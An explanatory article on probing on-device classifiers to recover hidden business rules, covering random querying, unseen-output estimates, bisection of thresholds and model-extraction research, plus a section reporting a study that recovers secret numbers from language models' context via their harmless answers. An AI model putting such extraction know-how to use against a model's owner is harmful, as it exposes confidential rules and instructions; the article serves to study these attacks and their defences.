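# How probing an on-device machine learning model reveals the pricing and classification rules inside it

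## On-device models and the rules inside them

An on-device model is a machine learning model that runs on the user's own phone, computer or browser instead of on a company's server. Many do harmless jobs, such as recognising a face or removing the background from a video call, and nobody cares much how they reach their answers. Others make business decisions, such as which offer a customer sees, how high an advertiser bids, or whether a platform accepts an uploaded picture. Their owners want to keep the rules behind these decisions secret, because competitors and some customers would like to know them.

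Whoever holds the device can feed the model made-up inputs and write down the answers. One input together with the output it returns is a query, and a prober is a person who sends queries to learn the model's rules rather than to use its service. In *Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models*, Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2022) described this as a privacy problem for the company, whereas most earlier work was about the privacy of the user. The group, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, added fuller experiments and a defence in *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023).

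### How a classifier reaches a decision

The models in question are classifiers, meaning that they pick one class from a fixed set. (A model that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, is a regression model.) A classifier takes in features, which are measured inputs such as a customer's income or the brightness of a pixel. From these it usually computes a score for each class, and it returns the class with the highest score as its label. In symbols, if f_c(x) is the score of class c for the input x, the label is

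M(x) = argmax_c f_c(x).

A model that chooses between two classes needs only one score and a threshold. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training sets the weights and the constant, which are the model's parameters, while a person sets the threshold. In the example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the threshold is 0.8, so a score of 0.9 yields the positive class and a score of 0.7 yields the negative class.

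The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. In the logistic example, it lies where σ(z) = 0.8, or z = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. With two features, this boundary is a straight line. If the owner lowers the threshold to 0.5, the line moves to z = 0, and inputs between the two lines get a different label even though no parameter has changed.

An invented bank makes a convenient running example. Its app looks at three features: yearly income from 0 to 100,000 dollars, card utilisation from 0 to 100% (the share of the credit limit that the customer is using), and tenure from 0 to 120 months (how long the customer has been with the bank). It then picks an offer by this rule:

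| Income | Further condition | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | Utilisation 50% or more | No offer |
| Under $30,000 | Utilisation under 50% | Basic card |
| $30,000 to under $80,000 | Utilisation 50% or more | Balance transfer |
| $30,000 to under $80,000 | Utilisation under 50% | Cash-back card |
| $80,000 or more | Tenure under 114 months | Travel card |
| $80,000 or more | Tenure 114 months or more | Fee waiver |

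This is a decision tree, a classifier that works through a chain of yes-or-no questions and needs no scores. It has five questions and six possible labels, counting "no offer" as one. A customer with an income of 52,000 dollars, utilisation of 35% and a tenure of 40 months gets the cash-back card. If her utilisation rises to 50%, she gets a balance transfer (an invitation to move debt from another card), so the decision boundary between these two offers is a flat surface at 50% utilisation. Her tenure makes no difference until her income reaches 80,000 dollars.

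A model trained on a bank's past sign-ups would rarely have edges this straight or numbers this round. The invented rule is therefore easier to recover than most real ones, and a method that works on it may still work poorly on others.

### Why the model sits on the device

Google's *Why On-Device Machine Learning?* and Atrey and colleagues give the same four reasons for app developers to run a model on the device. The answer comes faster, because no data has to travel to a server and back. Personal data stays with the user. The feature works without a connection. The company saves on servers, because the customer's own processor runs the model. Privacy carries extra weight for a bank, because regulation in finance and healthcare typically limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, as *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) notes.

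Phones have less memory and power than servers, so their models have to be smaller and are typically less capable. That limit is loosening. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mention the dedicated AI hardware in recent phones and the small versions of Google's generative model Gemma 4. But a model that picks offers doesn't need much space. The neural network that Atrey and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict which offers a telecommunications retailer's customers would sign up for was 560 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs.

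The company gives up control over how its model is queried. If the bank's model ran on a server, the bank would see every query and could charge for it, slow it down or refuse it. On the phone it can do none of this unless it builds the means into the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues say local models benefit users by giving them direct control over both the model and the data, and by shrinking the attack surface to the device. That is right for the user, but the bank has to defend its model against an attacker who already has the device.

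### What the owner wants to hide

Atrey and colleagues open their 2022 paper with a bank whose website uses an on-device model to choose a financial offer for each visitor. The bank expects each customer to know of only one offer, but a customer who keeps querying the model can learn what other offers exist and how they are distributed. In the 2023 version, the offers are for credit cards, and Atrey and colleagues add a social media platform that runs a model to accept or reject pictures according to whether they are authentic. Someone who works out the model's secret criterion can alter a forbidden picture slightly until it passes.

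"The rule" in these examples covers four different secrets, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **The list of possible outputs.** In the invented bank this is the six rows of the last column. A rival who learns only that the bank hands out fee waivers has learnt something about its strategy.
- **Who gets which output.** This is the business rule proper, the mapping from a customer's characteristics to a decision.
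- **The thresholds.** These are the exact points where the decision changes: 30,000 and 80,000 dollars, 50%, 114 months. A customer can act on them. Someone at 52% utilisation who knows about the 50% line can pay off a little debt before opening the app.
- **The parameters.** These are the numbers inside the model. In a decision tree the thresholds are among the parameters, so reading the file means reading the rule. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, and no single one of them is a cut-off for income.

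Someone who has all the parameters and the model's structure can run the model at will and, given time, work out the rest. Knowing the list reveals almost nothing about the other three. Between these extremes, knowing that a few particular customers got the cash-back card does not reveal where cash-back stops.

Atrey and colleagues are mainly concerned with a model's outputs and how it maps inputs to them. The first harm they name is that a prober can publish this information or sell it to competitors, coupon sites or price aggregators. The second is that a prober can corrupt later versions of the model, because companies often retrain on the queries they receive and a flood of strange ones would distort the result. This second harm occurs only if the app reports its queries to the company, so a prober working offline on a copy that reports nothing would not cause it.

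The two examples also differ in how directly the prober can use what he learns. In the image case, he can post the altered picture on the platform at once. In the bank case, finding that 114 months as a customer produces a fee waiver doesn't change how long he has been one, and the bank can still check his records before it honours the offer.

### The prober's position

Atrey and colleagues assume that a company trains a classifier on its own server and ships it to all users. The prober looks like any other user. He has the model on his device and starts with one "organic query", which is his own real data and the model's answer to it. Because the model runs offline, he can then query it as many times as he likes. The authors consider only services that people use once or occasionally, such as financial offers and insurance assessments, and exclude maps and fitness trackers, which run continuously.

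The genuine input gives the prober an example of a valid input and a known point inside one class. With three features, he could do without it. But random values for a picture with hundreds of pixels produce grey noise, so a real picture is the only sensible place to start.

How much else he sees depends on how the company has packaged the model. Atrey and colleagues distinguish two cases:

| What the prober can see | White-box | Black-box |
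|---|---|---|
| All the data the app collects | Yes | Yes |
| Which of these data the model uses | Yes | No |
| The final label | Yes | Yes |
| The score of each class | Yes | No |
| Architecture and parameters | Yes | No |
| Hidden representations | No | No |

Access is white-box when the model ships as an ordinary file in a standard format, inside a web page or an app's resource bundle, where people can find it with a browser's inspection tools or by looking through the bundle. Access is black-box when the developer compiles the model into the program or encrypts the file. The last row is odd, because anyone with the architecture and the parameters can also compute the hidden representations, which are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its answer. The point seems to be that these values are hard to interpret on their own. In their 2022 text, Atrey and colleagues had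 described white-box access more narrowly, as a view of the features and the predictions.

A black-box prober has hard-label access, meaning he sees only the chosen class, not how close the decision was. He also doesn't know at the outset which data matter. If the invented bank's app collects the phone's language, its screen size and a few hundred other items besides the three that affect the result, he has to vary everything, and each query takes longer.

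In the white-box case, someone who can read the parameters of the bank's decision tree doesn't need queries, because he can open the file and read the table. The file may even list the outputs in plain words, since Huang and colleagues note that model files for phones carry auxiliary resources such as labels alongside the structure and the weights. Queries are useful in the white-box case when the model is a neural network, because its weights don't directly show the rule.

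Atrey and colleagues assume a prober who cannot inspect the memory of a running program or extract the model or its code from RAM. This limit matters because an encrypted model generally has to be decrypted before it can run, and anyone with the right tools can then read it from memory. Huang and colleagues treat people who can do this as a standard type of attacker. They sort attackers by whether they control the model's inputs, access the stored model, or observe the program as it runs. In that scheme, the black-box prober belongs to the first group, the white-box prober also has the stored model, and Atrey and colleagues exclude the third group.

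Excluding memory access matters little for the attacks, because a prober who can read memory can do everything that one who can't can do. It matters much more for the defence that the 2023 paper proposes, which does its checking in memory and relies on the prober not looking there. In practice, many probers would not even need memory access. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a large study of mobile apps, found that 602 of the 1,468 apps that used on-device models (41%) left them entirely unprotected. The count is several years old and covers apps of all kinds, not just those with a pricing rule to hide, but it shows that developers have to take steps to limit probers to black-box access.

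### Two goals, A-1 and A-2

Atrey and colleagues give this prober two alternative goals. The model can return C classes, y_1 to y_C.

**Goal A-1** is to find every y_c. The paper describes this as exploiting output diversity, the range of different labels a model can give. For the cash-back customer with 52,000 dollars, it means finding inputs that produce the other five results. A black-box prober does not know C, so after seeing four or five different offers, the prober has no direct way to tell whether another remains.

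**Goal A-2** is to find inputs x′ that are close to the genuine input x and still return its class. The paper describes this as exploiting the decision boundary of that class. For the same customer, the full answer is any income from 30,000 to just under 80,000 dollars, with any utilisation under 50% and any tenure.

The name of the second goal, A-2, implies more than its definition requires. Changing the customer's income from 52,000 to 52,001 dollars leaves her with the cash-back card, so it meets A-2 but reveals almost nothing. In the image example, such a variation can be valuable in itself if the prober wanted to make that change to the picture. But locating a threshold requires finding inputs on both sides of it, where the outputs differ, so a high success rate at A-2 is not evidence that anyone has located one.

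### Why this should need fewer queries than copying the model

Earlier research on secrecy in machine learning had mostly focused on whether an outsider can copy a model, a process called model extraction or model stealing. The usual method is to send the model many inputs, record its answers, and train a second model on the pairs. Atrey and colleagues say this takes thousands of queries, whereas their own attacks begin to expose the mapping from inputs to outputs with as few as 50.

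The reasoning behind the contrast is sound, because a good copy needs examples from all over the input range, while goal A-1 needs only one hit per class. A copy is usually judged by its fidelity, which *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree. High fidelity especially requires examples near the boundaries, where a copy is most likely to be wrong. In the invented bank, a very lucky prober would need five queries beyond his genuine one to reach goal A-1, and could reach goal A-2 on the first try.

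Published studies support the figure of "thousands" of queries to copy a model, at least for image classifiers. *PRADA* (2018), a study of how to detect model theft, describes attacks that used 1,600 queries against a model that reads handwritten digits and 6,680 against one that reads traffic signs. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and grouped them by the most queries each had used. The lowest group runs up to 10,000 queries and the highest starts at a million. They caution that the researchers chose these limits, and that an attack may have needed fewer queries.

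A small linear model can be copied with few queries if it returns its score. Each query gives the prober an equation in the unknown parameters, and he can solve for them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that exact recovery takes one to four queries per parameter. A logistic regression on the bank's three features has four parameters, so 4 to 16 queries would copy it exactly, well under 50. An app that hides its model file could still reveal the score by displaying a percentage next to its decision. Such an app falls between the survey's white-box and black-box categories.

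So "far fewer queries" holds for large models and for probers who see only labels, and part of the reduction comes from pursuing a less demanding goal. A hundredfold reduction saves money on a server that charges for each answer, but a prober with a phone is assumed to have no query limit and pay nothing per query, so the reduction saves only a short wait. The number of queries matters mostly to the defender, because a program on the device that watches for suspicious use may have only a few dozen inputs in which to detect the probing.

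## Listing every output a model can give

The most direct way to reach goal A-1, seeing every label a model can return, is to feed it random inputs and record each new label. This takes no skill, and on a phone it uses only processor time. How long it takes depends almost entirely on how often random inputs produce the rarest label.

### Random queries as a coupon collection

Someone who buys cereal for the coupons inside faces the same problem. Each box holds one coupon from a fixed set, the buyer can't choose which, and he wants to know how many boxes he will need to complete the set. The easy version assumes that all coupons are equally common. *The mean and variance in coupons required to complete a collection* (2020) also covers the case where some are rarer than others, which is closer to how companies hand out offers.

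Suppose that a share p of all random queries lands on a particular output. One query misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the prober has seen it after n queries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the invented bank, the thresholds determine each output's share of the queries if the prober draws each feature uniformly, so that every value in its range is equally likely. Incomes of 80,000 dollars or more make up 20% of the income range, and tenures of 114 months or more make up 6 of the 120 months, or 5%. Therefore, 20% × 5% = 1% of the queries return the fee waiver.

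| Offer | Share of uniform queries | Chance of having seen it after 10 queries | After 50 queries | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% | 19 |
| Basic card | 15% | 80% | over 99.9% | 19 |
| Balance transfer | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| Cash-back card | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| Travel card | 19% | 88% | over 99.9% | 15 |
| Fee waiver | 1% | 10% | 39% | 299 |

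The chances in a column add up to the average number of different outputs seen, which is about 4.5 after 10 queries and 5.4 after 50. Seeing all six outputs takes 101 queries on average. It would take 14.7 if they were equally common, so nearly all the queries are spent waiting for the fee waiver.

Starting from the genuine customer (52,000 dollars, 35% utilisation, 40 months) and changing one feature at a time finds only four of the six outputs. Her unchanged profile gives one, changing her income gives the basic card and the travel card, and changing her utilisation gives the balance transfer. Changing her tenure has no effect. More queries of this kind cannot find the other two outputs, because "no offer" requires a low income together with high utilisation, and the fee waiver requires a high income together with a long tenure. *TabKD* (2026), a study of copying models that work on tables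 of data, raises a similar objection to an earlier query generator: it did not cover combinations of features systematically, and with many features it kept producing much the same inputs.

### Knowing when the list is complete

A white-box prober can usually count the outputs in the model file and stop when he has seen them all. A black-box prober doesn't know how many there are, so even if 50 queries have given him five different offers, each at least six times, he can't be sure he has seen every one.

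Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on this sort of question while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, state it with an urn: someone draws coloured balls, puts each one back, and wants to know what proportion of the balls have a colour he hasn't drawn yet. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of colours drawn exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of draws:

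unseen share ≈ f₁ / n.

When many outputs appear only once in a sample, the model can probably give many others that the sample missed. If a prober sends 200 random queries to a model with dozens of offers and sees 12 of the offers exactly once, the estimated chance that the next random query produces a new offer is 12/200 = 6%.

Lee and Böhme note that the Good–Turing estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also searched for better formulas built from the same counts. Those they found had a mean squared error roughly 80% of Good–Turing's, an improvement that wouldn't change a prober's decision.

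The formula is nearly useless for a model with few outputs, such as the bank's. After 50 queries the five common offers have each come up many times, so only the fee waiver can have appeared exactly once. There is a 61% chance that it hasn't appeared, which makes the estimated unseen share 0 when the true share is 1%, and a 31% chance that it has appeared once, which makes the estimate 2% when the true share is 0. The estimate and the true share both average about 0.6% over many attempts, but the estimate is wrong in about nine attempts out of ten. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) includes a general warning against assuming that nothing is missing, and cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution.

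The prober does better to use the first formula in reverse. If an output has a share of 1%, the chance that 299 queries all miss it is 5%. So after 299 queries, he can be 95% confident that any particular output he hasn't seen has a share below 1%. After 3,000 queries, the limit falls to 0.1%. It never reaches zero, so he can't be certain that his list includes every extremely rare offer. But his queries are free, so he can keep going until any output he might still be missing is too rare to matter to him.

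People who test software for security holes have the same problem. They use fuzzers, programs that feed software generated inputs, and a week without a crash doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and tested them on six open-source programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing. His fuzzer chose later inputs based on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of independent draws, but the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew. A prober who steers queries towards promising regions breaks the same assumption. The prober also has far fewer outputs to count than a fuzzer has branches, since a program can have millions of branches and most of them are rare.

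How much remains unseen also depends on what the prober counts. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) used Good–Turing reasoning to estimate how well training data cover the situations in which a wearable activity tracker will be used. In a public dataset, they found 14 distinct states when they counted only activities and 78 when they also distinguished sensor tilt and movement intensity. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The bank's prober can list six offers in a few hundred queries, but those queries cover very few of the combinations of income, utilisation and tenure that determine who gets each offer.

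### Three ways to list a retailer's offers

In 2022, Atrey and colleagues tried this on data from a large telecommunications retailer, which had run A/B tests on its website, showing each visitor one of several offers at random and recording who signed up. The data covered 30,000 sessions with about 900 features each, or about 17,000 after the researchers turned categories such as device type into yes-or-no columns. They trained one yes-or-no model per offer, and the combined model returned the offer with the highest score. They built one version as a small neural network and another as a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote.

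They timed three ways of finding every offer the neural network could return, averaging over 100 simulated users:

| Method | What the prober needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | The model for each offer, with its weights | 0.05 seconds |
| Random querying | The list of features the model uses | 1.5 seconds |
| Large-scale querying | Only the data the app collects, including 1,000 features the model ignores | 55 seconds |

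In model inversion, the prober picks an offer, starts from a random input, and calculates how a small change in each feature would raise that offer's score. He shifts the input accordingly and repeats until the model is close to certain. Atrey and colleagues needed fewer than five rounds per offer. The method removes the coupon-collector problem because the prober targets each offer in turn, so finding a rare one takes about as much work as finding a common one. However, it needs a model whose score changes smoothly, and a decision tree's score jumps at its thresholds and is flat everywhere else. The input it finds also need not resemble any customer, so the prober learns that the offer exists but little about who receives it.

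The 55 seconds for large-scale querying understates how long a black-box prober would need. The researchers knew how many offers there were, so they could stop timing when the last one appeared. A prober without the model file wouldn't know the total and would have to keep querying until he was satisfied that none were left.

After 5,000 random queries, the prober had seen around 80% of the random forest's offers. It needed far fewer queries to see all of the neural network's offers.

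### Activities and handwritten digits

The group's 2023 experiments on goal A-1 used two public datasets, HAR and MNIST, in place of the retailer's. HAR contains smartphone sensor readings from 30 volunteers who were walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down, with 561 features and six activity classes. MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each and ten classes. Atrey and colleagues trained a random forest, a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, with accuracies between 92% and 97%. They then simulated 100 probers, each starting from one genuine example and sending 100 queries drawn uniformly over the whole range of every feature.

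| Classes seen after 100 queries | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (6 classes) | 66.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits (10 classes) | 29.5% | 100% | 90.5% |

The typical prober saw all six activities from the logistic regression and the neural network, but only about four from the forest. With digits, they saw about three of the ten from the forest.

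Neither dataset contains a business rule, and the classes in both are roughly similar in size, which is rare for offers, so the results are useful mainly for comparing types of model. They also show that the figure of 50 queries from the earlier comparison with model copying can be misleading, because what 50 queries reveal varies a great deal between models.

More queries hardly helped against the forest, whose figure on the activity data was still about 67% after 5,000. By the formula above, a label with a share of only 0.06% would have had a 95% chance of turning up in that many queries. The missing activities must therefore occupy a tiny part of the input range, or perhaps no part that uniform queries ever reach.

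### Why a forest shows fewer labels

In 2022, Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that random queries that look nothing like the training data reveal less about forests than about neural networks, because forests cope better with outliers and respond less smoothly to changing inputs. They stated this explanation more firmly in their 2023 paper, attributing the result to the forests' robustness and "unsmooth" decision boundaries, but did not test it with an experiment.

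Lack of smoothness can't be the only explanation. The invented bank's rule is a single decision tree, whose output changes only in abrupt jumps, yet 50 uniform queries almost always find at least five of its six outputs.

The voting is a likelier cause. If each tree in a forest votes on random noise for class A with a probability of 60% and for class B with a probability of 40%, a single tree returns B in 40% of queries. If 101 such trees vote independently, B wins about 2% of the time, and with 501 trees it wins a few times in a million. Combining many votes turns a small lead into a near-certainty, so one or two classes win almost every random query and the others almost never appear. A logistic regression instead adds up hundreds of random values with different weights for each class, so the totals vary widely and each class wins some of the time. Running the same queries against a single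 tree trained on the same data would help decide between the two explanations, because a single tree has the sharp edges but no voting.

Random inputs can miss some of a neural network's labels too. Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, fed 600,000 pictures of black-and-white noise to networks that classify small images. For handwritten digits, the rarest label was six, which appeared 198 times, and for a similar dataset of clothing it was sneaker, which appeared 12 times. A prober using such noise would need about 9,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a six and about 150,000 for a sneaker. Atrey and colleagues' network, with a different design and a different kind of noise, had shown about nine of the ten digits within 100 queries. So neither a company nor a prober can rely on the type of model to predict whether random queries will reveal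 every output.

Someone who has the model can run even 150,000 queries quickly. Atrey and colleagues timed a compact version of their neural network at 0.087 milliseconds per query. At that speed, 150,000 queries would take about 13 seconds.

The forest seems protected only when the prober sends noise. In the activity experiment, it was 96% accurate on real sensor recordings, so it must have returned all six activities. Anyone with a few real recordings of each activity would have completed the list of outputs in minutes.

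### What unused features cost the prober

Atrey and colleagues added 1,000 irrelevant features to the 561 in the activity data to measure how much longer black-box probing takes when the prober varies everything the app collects. The time to reach the highest number of classes observed from each model rose from 0.28 to 54 seconds for the forest, from 0.095 to 19 seconds for the logistic regression, and from 0.093 to 18 seconds for the neural network. The largest slowdown was about 199-fold.

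Adding features that the model doesn't use did not increase the number of queries needed to list its outputs. The label depends only on the features the model uses, so random values in the others cannot change the share of queries that return each output. Each query takes longer, but with 1,000 extra features the total time stays under a minute, which would not deter anyone.

Atrey and colleagues report that 5,000 queries can take about 30 hours with 10,000 extra features, or roughly 22 seconds per query. That is surprisingly slow, since an ordinary processor draws 10,000 random numbers in a small fraction of a second. Most likely, the test program was slow at building and passing on such wide inputs, and a better-written one would take far less time. In 2022, Atrey and colleagues guessed from the shape of their curve that the running time grows exponentially with the number of unused features.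 There is no obvious reason why it should, since each extra feature adds only one more value to each query. The guess matters because they also proposed collecting surplus data as a defence.

A prober could try to discard the irrelevant features first. He would keep half of the features at their real values, randomise the other half, and drop that half if the label never changed. But this could discard a feature that matters only for some customers. Tenure has no effect on the offer for the customer with an income of 52,000 dollars, so the prober would drop it along with the phone's language and screen size, and would never find the fee waiver. He would have to repeat the test from several starting points, including one with a high income.

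When Atrey and colleagues randomised only half of the features in the activity data, 1,000 queries uncovered at most about 70% of the classes.

### The range of offers and their distribution

Uniform queries show how much of the input range leads to each offer, but not how many customers receive it, which a competitor would want to know. Atrey and colleagues wrote of their bank example that a prober who makes enough queries "can learn the probability distribution of the potential offers". With uniform queries, this is true only of the distribution over the input range.

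Suppose that 40% of the bank's customers earn under 30,000 dollars, 50% earn from 30,000 to just under 80,000, and 10% earn 80,000 or more, and that utilisation and tenure are still spread evenly.

| Offer | Share of uniform queries | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 15% | 20% |
| Basic card | 15% | 20% |
| Balance transfer | 25% | 25% |
| Cash-back card | 25% | 25% |
| Travel card | 19% | 9.5% |
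| Fee waiver | 1% | 0.5% |

The uniform queries overstate the shares of customers who get the travel card and the fee waiver by a factor of two. Sending a million more would reduce the sampling noise but not this error. Uniform queries could also understate a share. High earners tend to be older, and if 30% of them had been with the bank for at least 114 months, the fee waiver would reach 3% of customers, three times its share of the uniform queries.

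To learn the customers' shares, the prober needs realistic profiles, meaning made-up customers whose incomes, card use and tenures occur about as often, and in the same combinations, as among the bank's real customers. Public statistics supply part of the information needed to make them. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, copied models for tabular data, including one trained on census records and three on medical data, without having any of the original records. They invented queries in two ways, drawing each feature either uniformly between its minimum and maximum or from a bell curve with the right mean and variance. The bell curve produced better copies on all four datasets.

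Their experiment makes the method look a little better than it would in practice, because the "public" statistics in the main tests came from a held-out part of the same dataset. National income tables would match a particular bank's customers less closely. Tasumi and colleagues also drew each numerical feature separately, which would miss the link between age, income and tenure that mattered so much for the fee waiver above.

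Realistic inputs matter more for pictures and text, where random values produce only noise. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent a secret model public images or Wikipedia text unrelated to its task. With 30,000 queries, their copies agreed with the originals 4.7 times as often as copies made from uniform noise for image classifiers, and 2.1 times as often for text classifiers. Even slightly more lifelike noise helps. When Roberts and colleagues compared types of noise on the digit model, uniform noise gave a copy with 12% accuracy, little better than guessing among ten digits, while noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to match gave one with 98%.

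All three studies judged queries by how good a copy they produced, but the best queries for copying a model may not be the best for listing all its outputs. In the bank example, the fee waiver comes up half as often with realistic profiles, so the prober would need 598 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, compared with 299 uniform queries. With three features, uniform queries are better for finding rare offers, but only realistic profiles can be used to estimate how common those offers are. With hundreds of features, uniform queries may miss offers that hundreds of real customers receive every day, in which case realistic profiles are better for both purposes.

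A more ambitious prober can train a program to write the queries. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) describes a generator that is rewarded for spreading its queries evenly over the model's labels. Copies made this way were about as good as those from the best earlier methods and took much less computation. Such a generator seems well suited to listing outputs, though it can only be pushed towards labels the prober knows about. The prober would also learn nothing about customers from its queries, because the generator is trained to produce each label equally often.

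Even with perfect profiles, the prober would learn only the model's decisions. If the bank checks a customer's records before honouring a fee waiver, fewer people get one than the model's outputs suggest.

### Models that write text

A language model has no fixed list of labels to collect. If a company put one on a phone as a shopping assistant, the secret would more likely be in its context, the text it is given before it answers. That text might include an instruction never to sell below a certain price, and the prober would then want to recover that price.

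Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much harmless answers reveal about such a number. They told eight commercial models to keep a random number secret, then sent them unrelated requests. None of the models revealed the number when asked for it directly. The researchers trained separate decoding programs on answers from the same models, with secrets they had planted, and used these programs to guess the number from the harmless answers alone. The programs recovered two-digit secrets every time from two of the models and nearly every time from several others. The best result for four-digit secrets was an exact match in 82% of cases. For two of the eight models, the guesses were never better than chance on secrets of four or more digits.

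The researchers propose that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, so a prober can identify the number by noticing that it is missing. Across the eight models, those that avoided the number more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones, and gives little information about the order among the leaky ones. A more forceful instruction to keep the number secret made it easier to recover on two of the three models for which the researchers describe the effect of wording.

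The conditions favored the attacker because the secrets were random digits of a length he knew and he could query the same model freely beforehand. A company's price floor would be less random, which could make it easier or harder to guess.

All eight models ran in the cloud, and the researchers reached them only through their public interfaces, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a small model on a phone. Fairoze and colleagues found that more capable models leaked more, and the two resistant models were lighter versions in their makers' ranges, so a phone-sized model might leak less in this way. But its instructions would have to be on the phone, and a prober who found them in the app's files could read the price directly.

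## Locating the point where a decision changes

Random querying produces made-up customers and the offer each one received. The prober can narrow down the location of a threshold by starting with two customers who received different offers. The decision changes somewhere between them, so the prober tests the midpoint, keeps the half that still contains the change, and repeats. This method is called bisection, or binary search.

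### Halving the interval

The bank customer with an income of 52,000 dollars, utilisation of 35% and a tenure of 40 months gets the cash-back card. If the prober changes only her income, to 0, the model returns the basic card, so a boundary lies between 0 and 52,000. He then halves this interval with each query. At 26,000 he gets the basic card, which moves the lower end up to 26,000. He gets cash-back at 39,000 and 32,500, the basic card at 29,250, and cash-back at 30,875. After ten halvings the interval is 51 dollars wide and contains 30,000.

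In general, q queries shrink an interval of width R to R/2^q, so reaching a precision of ε takes

log₂(R/ε) queries, rounded up.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, show that the number of queries needed to locate one numeric threshold in a decision tree grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare this with random sampling, where the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. A prober who draws incomes at random needs roughly 2,000 queries to narrow the 30,000-dollar threshold to an interval of about 100 dollars.

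Tramèr and colleagues also used this search on models they had trained themselves on Amazon's cloud service. The service sorted each numeric feature into bins that held equal numbers of training examples, and the researchers found the bin edges by watching for changes in the returned score. Besides exposing the rule, such edges in a bank's model would show how its customers' incomes are distributed, which uniform queries cannot reveal. A prober who sees only labels would find only the edges where the decision changes.

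### The five thresholds of the bank's rule

| Threshold | Labels at the two ends | Interval | Precision | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, $30,000 | Basic card at $0, cash-back at $52,000 | $52,000 | $100 | 10 |
| Income, $80,000 | Cash-back at $52,000, travel card at $100,000 | $48,000 | $100 | 9 |
| Utilisation, 50%, middle incomes | Cash-back at 35%, balance transfer at 100% | 65 points | 1 point | 7 |
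| Utilisation, 50%, low incomes | Basic card at 35%, no offer at 100% | 65 points | 1 point | 7 |
| Tenure, 114 months, high incomes | Travel card at 40 months, fee waiver at 120 | 80 months | 1 month | 7 |

The searches take 40 queries, and five more establish the labels at the far ends.

The table applies only if the prober already knows where to search. Finding one customer who gets the fee waiver takes about 100 random queries on average, more than all five searches combined. The same difficulty appears in the theory of linear classifiers. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) cites an upper bound on the number of queries that grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the rarer class's share. Trying every combination of the features' lowest and highest values would find the fee waiver within eight queries, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature and passes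 a million at 20 features.

With only three features, the prober could query every possible customer instead of using bisection. At steps of 100 dollars, one point and one month, there are 12 million of them. At the 0.087 milliseconds per query that Atrey and colleagues measured for their small network, this would take about 17 minutes. He would then have the whole rule at that precision, including any threshold he hadn't thought to look for. Ten features with 100 values each would give 10^20 combinations, which is too many to query, so he would have to search for the thresholds.

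### Third labels and missed boundaries

Suppose the model returns the basic card at an income of 0 and the travel card at 100,000. At the midpoint, 50,000, it returns a third label, cash-back. There must be a boundary on each side of 50,000, one more than the prober knew about, and he can bisect both halves to find them.

His search can miss the extra region if it is narrow. Suppose the bank also sends balance transfers to people who earn between 60,000 and 61,000 dollars, whatever their utilisation. A search between 52,000 and 100,000 would query 76,000, then 88,000, 82,000, 79,000 and 80,500, and would settle on the threshold at 80,000 without testing any income in that band. If both ends of a search return the same label, he has no reason to look between them. Tramèr and colleagues had this problem with decision trees. When two inputs differ in one feature and return the same answer, their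 search misses any split between them.

A cleverer search doesn't help. Wang and Dughmi consider a rule that singles out one position among n. The learner needs on the order of n queries in the worst case, because each negative answer eliminates only one position. To be sure of catching a band 1,000 dollars wide, the prober must test incomes no more than 1,000 dollars apart, or about 100 of them. A phone can easily run that many tests for one feature. But a band may exist only for particular values of several other features, and then the prober must again test combinations.

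### How much one label can tell

A label from a set of C classes carries at most log₂ C bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Identifying a threshold among 1,000 possible positions takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or just under 10. No method can guarantee finding it in fewer than ten yes-or-no queries, and bisection never needs more than ten. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes the task as sending the log₂ n bits that identify one of n positions through the answers.

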